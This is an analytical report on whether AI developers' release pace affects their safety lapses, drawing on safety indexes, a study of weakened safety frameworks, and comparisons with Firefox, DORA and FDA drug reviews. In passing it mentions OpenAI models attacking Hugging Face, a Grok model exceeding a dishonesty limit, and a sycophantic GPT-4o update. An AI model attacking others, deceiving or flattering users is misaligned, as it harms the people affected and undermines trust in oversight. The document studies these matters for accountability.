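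The method works only if the two groups were equally honest, and Dyck and colleagues cite earlier studies that found Andersen's clients no worse than others. AI has had no comparable event. OpenAI has faced far more scrutiny since its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and investigators may yet uncover older lapses. But OpenAI came under scrutiny because of its own failure, not an auditor's, so any hidden lapses found there would be poor evidence of how many other developers have.

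Auditing randomly chosen releases would solve this problem. If a regulator examined 20 of them in full and found six lapses, two of which the public already knew about, *d* would be about a third, though the small numbers would leave a wide margin of error. Nuclear regulation offers a precedent for correcting such estimates. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used records of more than 1,000 inspections to study violation rates at reactors, allowing for undetected violations. Nobody has comparable inspection records for AI developers.

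### Fast firms in the AI Safety Index

Without lapse rates, people tend to compare developers using published scores. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute graded nine developers on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The table shows the five whose median gap between flagship releases is known, alongside their scores in Wang and colleagues' August 2025 study of White House commitments.

| Developer | Median flagship gap, early 2026 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | White House study |
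|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 49 days | 2.28 (C) | 83% |
| Anthropic | 71.5 days | 2.66 (C+) | 80% |
| Google | 93 days | 2.01 (C) | 77% |
| xAI | about 135 days | 0.65 (F) | did not sign |
| Meta | 368 days | 1.32 (D+) | 67% |

The three fastest firms took the top three places in the Index, ahead of Meta and xAI. If speed were the main cause of poor safety practice, they should have ranked lowest. But the comparison covers only five firms, and even if grades were unrelated to pace, the three fastest would take the top three places one time in ten.

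Cooperating with the Index also improves a firm's score. Seven reviewers judged the companies on 37 indicators, using public information up to 3 June 2026 and the companies' answers to a survey. Five of the nine developers answered the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) and took the top five places. Careful firms may be more willing to answer, but the survey also let firms supply unpublished information, and taking part was itself one of the indicators. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't return the survey, which may explain part of its fall.

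Mistral, which finished last, objected that the method penalises developers of open models, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. It argued that its business customers can add the safety controls they need. The complaint is fair for some indicators, such as protection against retraining that removes safeguards, but it does not explain why Mistral had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

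The Index was not designed to measure lapses per release. Its indicators include military contracts, user privacy, whistleblower protection and whether a company endorsed a statement on superintelligence. Reviewers chose their own weights within each area. For risk assessment, they considered only a company's current flagship models, so a developer that published a good report on its flagship and nothing on four smaller models could get the same grade as one that reported on all five. The institute also acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

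### What the White House study could not count

The study of White House commitments is closer to the question, because Wang and colleagues scored companies on what they had promised. They took the wording of their 30 indicators from the commitments and accepted only the companies' public documents as evidence, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

When an indicator concerned a specific model, Wang and colleagues looked only at each company's flagship at the end of 2024. This was a reasonable way to treat companies equally, but the results can't be used to calculate a lapse rate. In effect, *N* was one for every company, whether it had released two models that year or ten. Only seven of the 30 indicators concern public reports on models. Others cover topics such as bug bounties, watermarks and education.

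Wang and colleagues also did not lower a company's score for breaking a commitment. They gave credit for steps towards a commitment even if the company also acted against it. A developer that published one excellent system card and skipped the next three could therefore keep full marks for reporting.

All six disputed release decisions came after the study's cut-off date. OpenAI, which had the highest score, made three of them, and Google, which came third, made two. The scores may have been a poor guide to conduct, or OpenAI and Google may have given critics more releases and documents to check.

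Firms that release models more slowly have missing reports too. xAI had published no system card for Grok 4 when Fortune asked about one in July 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

### Culture and money behind both pace and conduct

A company's culture can affect both how often it releases models and how well it keeps its promises, so comparing firms may completely hide any effect of release pace. Leaders who care about safety might hire many testers, which lets the company release often and still publish good reports. Leaders who care mainly about beating rivals might also demand frequent releases but tolerate missing tests.

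The invented figures below describe a careful firm and a careless firm, each of which doubles its releases.

| | Releases in a slow year | Lapse rate | Releases in a fast year | Lapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful firm | 6 | 5% | 12 | 8% |
| Careless firm | 2 | 20% | 4 | 25% |

Both firms lapse on a larger share of their releases when they speed up. But in either year, the careful firm releases three times as many models as the other and lapses on a much smaller share of them. A researcher who compared only the two firms would therefore conclude that speed does no harm, or even helps. The ranking in the AI Safety Index could hide the same effect of speed within each firm, so it does not refute the pace explanation.

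Money could have a similar effect. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The members include Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which can afford both frequent releases and large safety teams. The forum also publishes technical guidance intended partly to help companies meet their commitments, so membership itself may have helped.

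The Future of Life Institute warns that its focus on documents may lead it to undervalue culture, which is hard to measure from outside. Outsiders can more easily check who has the power to stop a launch. The institute's reviewers recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and they could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic's framework described in detail something close to a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic also had the best governance grade in the Index and no part in the six disputes. This fits the culture explanation, but one firm is too little evidence to establish it, and a well-described position may have little power.

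### Promises that change between counts

Even an accurate count of lapses can fall without any improvement in conduct, because developers can loosen their promises. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks. He split the versions into 710 individual commitments, traced them through 12 revisions, and recorded whether each became stronger or weaker. He counted a change if it altered what the commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would publish, or what would follow from a test result.

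Of the 306 traced changes, 230 (75%) weakened or removed a commitment or moved it to another document. Leaving out the eight that only moved a commitment barely changes this share. The share was 94% in OpenAI's one traced revision and 82% and 93% in Anthropic's two. At Google DeepMind it was 74% in one revision and 38% in the next, and at Meta it was 46%. At xAI it ranged from 25% to 71%, leaving out a revision with a single change.

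OpenAI and Anthropic, which release fastest, have the highest shares. Frequent launches may make strict promises harder to keep. But Anthropic also made more detailed promises than most firms, which gave it more to weaken, so the pattern is only suggestive.

Two of the changes affect how critics count lapses. In 2025 OpenAI added a footnote under which models that it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from a model below its "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The footnote was not among the 12 changes to the framework that OpenAI listed. In June 2026 xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty, which Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded the year before, with a general test of whether risks are acceptable. It published no account of the revision. If a new xAI model scored 72% on the dishonesty test, critics could no longer point to a numerical limit that it had exceeded.

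Narrowing a promise can greatly reduce the number of recorded lapses. Suppose a developer makes 12 releases a year, eight of them derivative models, and has a 10% chance at each release of failing to do a promised piece of safety work. It should expect 1.2 lapses a year. If it then exempts derivative models from the promise, the expected number falls by two-thirds, to 0.4, even though its behavior hasn't changed.

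The 75% excludes 173 new commitments, which Zhu counted separately because they had no earlier version to compare. If they are included, weakened and removed commitments make up about 48% of all changes. New commitments give a firm more promises to break, so revising a framework can also increase the number of lapses. The count also gives every change equal weight, although dropping a promise to pause matters far more than softening one about staff discussions. Meta, for example, added 57 commitments in a single revision, but it also changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

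Zhu also measured whether developers told readers what had changed. In revisions that came with some explanation, developers didn't clearly identify 64% of the changes, and for 30% of the changes they didn't mention even the general subject. They failed to clearly announce 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Zhu doesn't infer that firms meant to hide anything, since the people who write a list of changes may emphasise the parts they are proud of.

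The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. He checked his work with several Claude models. Agreement was high on whether a commitment had become weaker, but lower on how clearly the developer had announced the change. The finding that most traced changes weakened a commitment is therefore more reliable than the exact share of silent changes. Zhu published the texts and his coding decisions, so anyone can check both results.

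California's requirement to justify changes to a framework has not visibly changed the pattern. The share of weakened commitments was 78% in revisions made before the law took effect in January 2026 and 72% in later ones. The share of unannounced changes rose slightly, from 60% to 67%, but both comparisons are based on only a few revisions.

A developer can also replace a file without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, two of which changed a commitment. A critic who reads only the current framework could miss a lapse if the developer has since removed the promise. To compare conduct over time, researchers should judge each release against the framework in force at the time and against one fixed earlier version. If the number of lapses declines under the first measure but not the second, the promises have changed more than the conduct.

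### Comparing a firm with itself

Following one firm over time removes many of the differences between companies, because a firm's leaders, products and habits usually change less from one year to the next than they differ between, say, Anthropic and xAI. Mengesha and colleagues point out that biased reporting also distorts trends less, as long as the bias stays the same. If outsiders discover 30% of a firm's lapses every year, and known lapses rise from 3% to 6% of its releases, the true rate has doubled from 10% to 20%. The true rate would also have doubled if outsiders discovered any other constant share, so the researcher doesn't need to know what the share is.

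The competing explanations make different predictions for a firm that triples its releases.

| Explanation | What should happen at the firm |
|---|---|
| Volume alone | Lapses triple, and the share of releases with a lapse stays the same |
| Pace | The share rises, especially for releases that follow the previous one closely |
| Scrutiny | Known lapses rise with outside attention, mainly those that are hard to see |
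| Culture | The share changes after new leaders or controls arrive, whatever the pace |
| Looser promises | The share falls under the current framework but not under a fixed earlier one |

The chance of detecting a lapse can also change within one firm, as it surely did at OpenAI after July 2026. Researchers can limit this problem by focusing on missing and late reports, which anyone can check. They can also record how many days late each report was, not just whether it was late. If two groups of releases differ in average delay by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual spread, about 16 releases in each group are enough to detect the difference. The real number would be higher because most reports appear on the day of release, but it could still be far below 200.

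The histories available so far show no consistent pattern. As releases sped up, OpenAI gave testers less time, but Anthropic's published testing windows grew and Google's model cards began to appear on time. However, Google's newer cards relied on older assessments, and California's reporting law took effect during the same period. A better study would compare a firm that sped up with one that didn't over the same months, so that any new law would affect both.

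Researchers would learn most from changes of pace that a firm did not choose. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, days after its public release, citing national security. An OpenAI model later faced similar restrictions. If either company tested its next models for longer or reported on them more fully, while its leaders and safety framework stayed the same, the added time would be a plausible cause. But the restrictions also brought more official scrutiny, which could have the same effect.

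Developers could make such comparisons much easier by publishing three dates for every release: when testers received the final version, when outsiders could first use it, and when the safety report appeared. Every developer already has these dates, and publishing them would not help an attacker.

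## What software and drug approval show about speed and failure

No AI developer has made enough releases to show whether speed itself causes failures. Software companies and drug regulators have much longer records, which researchers have used to study what happens when products reach the public faster. These studies measure failures such as crashes and withdrawn drugs, not broken promises, so they test only one part of the pace explanation, the idea that less time leads to worse work.

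### Firefox before and after 2011

The non-profit Mozilla used to release a major version of its web browser, Firefox, about once a year. In March 2011 it began switching to a new version every six weeks, partly to compete with Google's Chrome. After the first six-week release, Mozilla said on its blog that small, frequent releases also improve quality.

In *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues tested that claim on the seven major and 29 minor Firefox versions released in 2010 and 2011. Firefox 3.6 and 4 followed the old schedule and Firefox 5 to 9 followed the new one, so the study compares the two schedules within one organisation. In *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality*, Khomh, Adams and colleagues (2015) extended the work and asked Mozilla staff about the results.

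| Measure | Slow releases | Fast releases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported after release, per day | Similar | Similar | No significant difference (*p* = 0.3) |
| Crashes per day, median | Similar | Similar | No significant difference (*p* = 0.73) |
| Running time before a crash, median | 660 seconds | 360 seconds | Significantly shorter with fast releases |
| Time to fix a bug, median | 16 days | 6 days | Significantly quicker with fast releases |
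| Share of bugs fixed during testing | Higher | Lower | Significantly lower with fast releases (*p* = 0.003) |

Mozilla released major versions almost nine times as often without a detectable rise in bugs or crashes. This is evidence against a large effect of release speed, but a small or moderate effect could have gone unnoticed because daily crash counts for versions released on the slower schedule ranged from under 10,000 to about 200,000.

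The faster repairs are less impressive than they look. Khomh and colleagues timed only the bugs that developers fixed, and concluded that developers were pushing harder bugs into later releases. If a team fixes the easy bugs and postpones the rest, its median repair time falls even if nobody works faster. *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (2021) summarises a later comparison of 72,114 Firefox issue reports, which also found quicker fixes under the fast schedule. But Mozilla then took longer to build those fixes into the product, so users did not necessarily get them sooner.

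The shorter running time before a crash is the main evidence that quality suffered. A Mozilla engineer objected that Firefox 4 had been a crisis for the organisation, which was changing how the browser used memory and handled crashes at about the same time. The fast schedule may not be why the browser crashed sooner. The favourable results are open to the same objection, since projects to reduce crashes could have hidden damage from the faster schedule. Only two of the six employees the researchers contacted replied, and the study covers one product.

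Firefox's "rapid release" schedule also left months to test each version. Each version spent six weeks in each of three test channels, at least 18 weeks in all, before its general release. The channels reached about 100,000 people, then a million, then ten million. In the terms used earlier for AI testing, Mozilla cut the gap between releases, *G*, to six weeks but kept the time in testing, *T*, at 18 weeks or more by testing three versions at once. A crash that affected one user in 100,000 would turn up about once in the smallest channel and about 100 times in the largest, before the version reached more than 100 million people.

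The pace was still too fast for many companies, which stayed on old versions because they had no time to adapt their own systems. Mozilla created a slower edition for them. Business customers who ask AI suppliers for a fixed model version want much the same thing.

### The DORA surveys

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme within Google Cloud, surveyed nearly 5,000 software workers in June and July 2025 for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). About 16% said their teams put changes into use several times a day, and about 24% said theirs did so less than once a month.

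DORA compares speed with two measures of failure. The change fail rate is the share of deployments that need immediate repair, for example by rolling back to the previous version. The rework rate is the share of deployments that are unplanned and happen only because something went wrong while the software was in use.

DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is "a myth". If speed caused failure, the fastest teams should have been the least stable, but two of DORA's seven groups, with 40% of respondents, were both fast and stable. Another 15% of respondents were slow and stable, and 17% were slow and unstable.

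That conclusion is too strong. The survey shows that teams can be both fast and stable, but skill and good tools may explain both, so it doesn't show that a given team could speed up without more failures. DORA itself recommends comparing the same application over time. Its example of the danger of speed without stability is also odd, because the group it names had low throughput, meaning that its changes moved into use slowly.

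The answers are self-reported, and DORA's measure of failure, the change fail rate, did not fit statistically with its other measures, according to RedMonk (2025), a research firm that follows software developers. In 2024 DORA added the rework rate and moved the time needed to recover from a failure into its measure of speed, so a team that recovers quickly now counts as faster rather than more stable. Comparisons between results from before and after the change therefore need care.

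### AI-written code

AI coding tools provide a more direct test because they let the same developers produce far more changes. In DORA's 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI use was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability, according to Encore (2026). In 2025, greater AI use was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. Of the outcomes DORA studied, only individual effectiveness was more strongly linked to AI use than instability was.

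DORA's explanation is that AI speeds up writing code more than checking it. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions* says developers use much of the time they save to verify what the AI wrote. Google Cloud (2025) adds that more changes lead to instability where teams lack strong automated tests and fast feedback. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that under constant pressure to move faster, "stability kind of comes second".

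DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) calls the extra failures an "instability tax" and predicts that they will be temporary. It relies on the 2025 survey, so it does not show that the problem has started to fade. Google, which runs DORA, sells AI coding tools and so has a reason to hope the prediction is right.

The 2026 report includes a worked example that separates the effect of more deployments from the effect of a higher failure rate. A company makes 50 deployments a year, of which 5% fail. Each failure causes four hours of downtime at $100,000 an hour. With AI, the company makes 56 deployments a year, of which 6% fail.

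- Before: 50 × 5% = 2.5 failures, costing $1 million.
- After: 56 × 6% = 3.36 failures, costing $1.344 million.

InfoQ (2026) reported this extra cost as $344,000. If the failure rate had stayed at 5%, the six additional deployments would have cost $120,000. The other $224,000 comes from the higher failure rate. DORA assumed all these numbers for illustration, so the example shows only how to do the calculation.

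Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* gives much more alarming figures from the company's own data, though some blogs have wrongly credited them to DORA. It links AI use in 2026 to a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request (a proposed code change) and a 441% rise in the median time changes spend in review. Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, and its customers may not be typical. But its figures point in the same direction as DORA's and suggest that human review is the bottleneck.

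Companies can respond to faster development by expanding their checks. With the help of AI, Spotify, the music service, more than doubled the number of code changes it merged each month. It then changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

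A new drug goes through one long review before anyone can sell it in the United States. Since the 1990s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed drugs to deadlines in return for fees from drug companies. By 2008 it aimed to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. No law forces the FDA to meet the deadlines, but it has promised not to miss them too often.

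In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), published in the New England Journal of Medicine, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that FDA approvals bunched in the weeks before review deadlines. They then compared new drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds ratio for approvals just before the deadline | 95% confidence interval |
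|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the most serious on an American drug label | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The estimates are large but very imprecise, because few drugs are ever withdrawn.

The FDA challenged the data, and the researchers published revised estimates. Small corrections can greatly change the results of a study like this. In an invented example, regulators later withdraw five of 100 drugs approved just before a deadline and two of 200 approved at other times, which gives an odds ratio of 5.2. If two of those five withdrawn drugs actually belong in the other group, the ratio drops to 1.6. The table gives the original figures, which are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

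KFF Health News reports that drugs approved shortly before the deadline had more safety problems than those given additional time. This makes it less likely that last-minute approvals were riskier only because the drugs were harder to judge. Reviewers can settle easy cases early and may argue over doubtful ones until time runs out, but drugs approved after the deadline took even longer to review, so if difficulty were the whole explanation, they should have been at least as risky. Difficulty could still be the explanation if reviewers used the extra time to reject the worst drugs or add warnings at approval.

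In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three others again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. They suggested that deadlines may interfere with discussion late in the review. The evidence is observational, but it supports the idea that a deadline can do harm when reviewers still have unanswered questions.

### Frequent changes and shortened reviews

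Mozilla and the FDA both became faster. Mozilla shortened the wait between versions and tested several at once, while the FDA's deadlines limited the time reviewers had with each drug. A firm's release cadence measures the kind of speed Mozilla gained, but it gives little information about how much time the firm allows for testing each release.

Software teams can also tolerate some failures because they can reverse them. Suppose each fault affects 1,000 people a day until it is fixed. A slow firm that has one fault a year and takes 16 days to fix it causes 16,000 person-days of harm. A fast firm that has two faults a year but fixes each in six days causes 12,000. But if each fault does all its damage in the first hour, the quicker repairs don't help, and the fast firm does twice as much harm.

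Frequent release is therefore reasonably safe when each change is small, automatic tests cover the likely faults, and the firm can notice a failure and undo it quickly. Small changes also make testing and reversal easier, because engineers who changed one thing know what to test and what to reverse. Mozilla made exceptions to its six-week schedule for urgent repairs, and *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017) warns that urgent patches could introduce faults of their own.

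### Which AI releases resemble which case

| AI release | Closer comparison | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small update to a hosted model, with tests for the behaviour it could change | Firefox | The developer can compare versions and restore the old one |
| Several training changes combined in one chatbot update | Between the two | Rollback is possible, but the changes can interact in ways that no test covers |
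| Cheaper model, clearly weaker than one tested recently | Firefox | The earlier tests cover most of the risk |
| New flagship with much stronger abilities | Drug review | Testers need time to find out what the model can do |
| Outside evaluation that must end by a launch date | Drug review | The deadline can cut off unfinished work |
| Open-weight model | Drug review, but with no recall | The developer has one chance to decide |

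OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, which combined several changes, belongs in the second row. Releasing the changes separately on a faster schedule, and testing each one, might have been safer than the slower schedule OpenAI followed.

The label on a release does not reliably show whether it should be compared to a software update or a new drug. A software engineer can read exactly which lines of code a patch changes, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. A short round of further training may change the model's behaviour in areas the developer did not mean to touch, so the developer has to measure how much its abilities have changed.

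### Where the comparisons fail

Mozilla's method of testing Firefox on progressively larger groups relied on faults affecting users and on the browser reporting them, as it did automatically whenever it crashed. A chatbot that helps someone plan an attack doesn't crash, and the user has a strong reason not to report it. The developer needs to find a dangerous capability before any malicious user does, because one successful attack may be enough to cause a disaster.

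Rollback cannot undo that kind of harm. Restoring the previous model stops new users from getting dangerous instructions, but it cannot take back those the newer model has already given out. DORA's finding that 40% of teams were both fast and stable is therefore not evidence that a developer can safely release a model that may pose a weapons risk and fix it later. Under DORA's measures, such a release would count as a success if the service stayed online.

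Drug approval is a closer match than software for severe risks, but the FDA reviews a company's evidence and can refuse to let it sell the drug, while AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model. Developers can therefore move a deadline more easily than the FDA can, but they also have a financial interest in keeping it. The drug studies can't show which of these differences matters more. They also can't show how many weeks an AI evaluation needs, because reviewing finished clinical trials is very different work.

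Drugs also stay the same for years while millions of patients take them, which gives researchers time to discover rare side effects. But a developer may replace an AI model within weeks. If a rare fault takes months of use to appear, the model may be gone by then, and its successor may have inherited the fault before anyone traced it.

Researchers could still apply the drug study's method to AI by comparing models released just before a publicly announced date with models whose developers missed the date, and counting the faults that emerged in each group over the same number of weeks. They would need many more releases with announced dates than there have been so far, and they would have to allow for delays caused by weak performance, as with Gemini 3.5 Pro.
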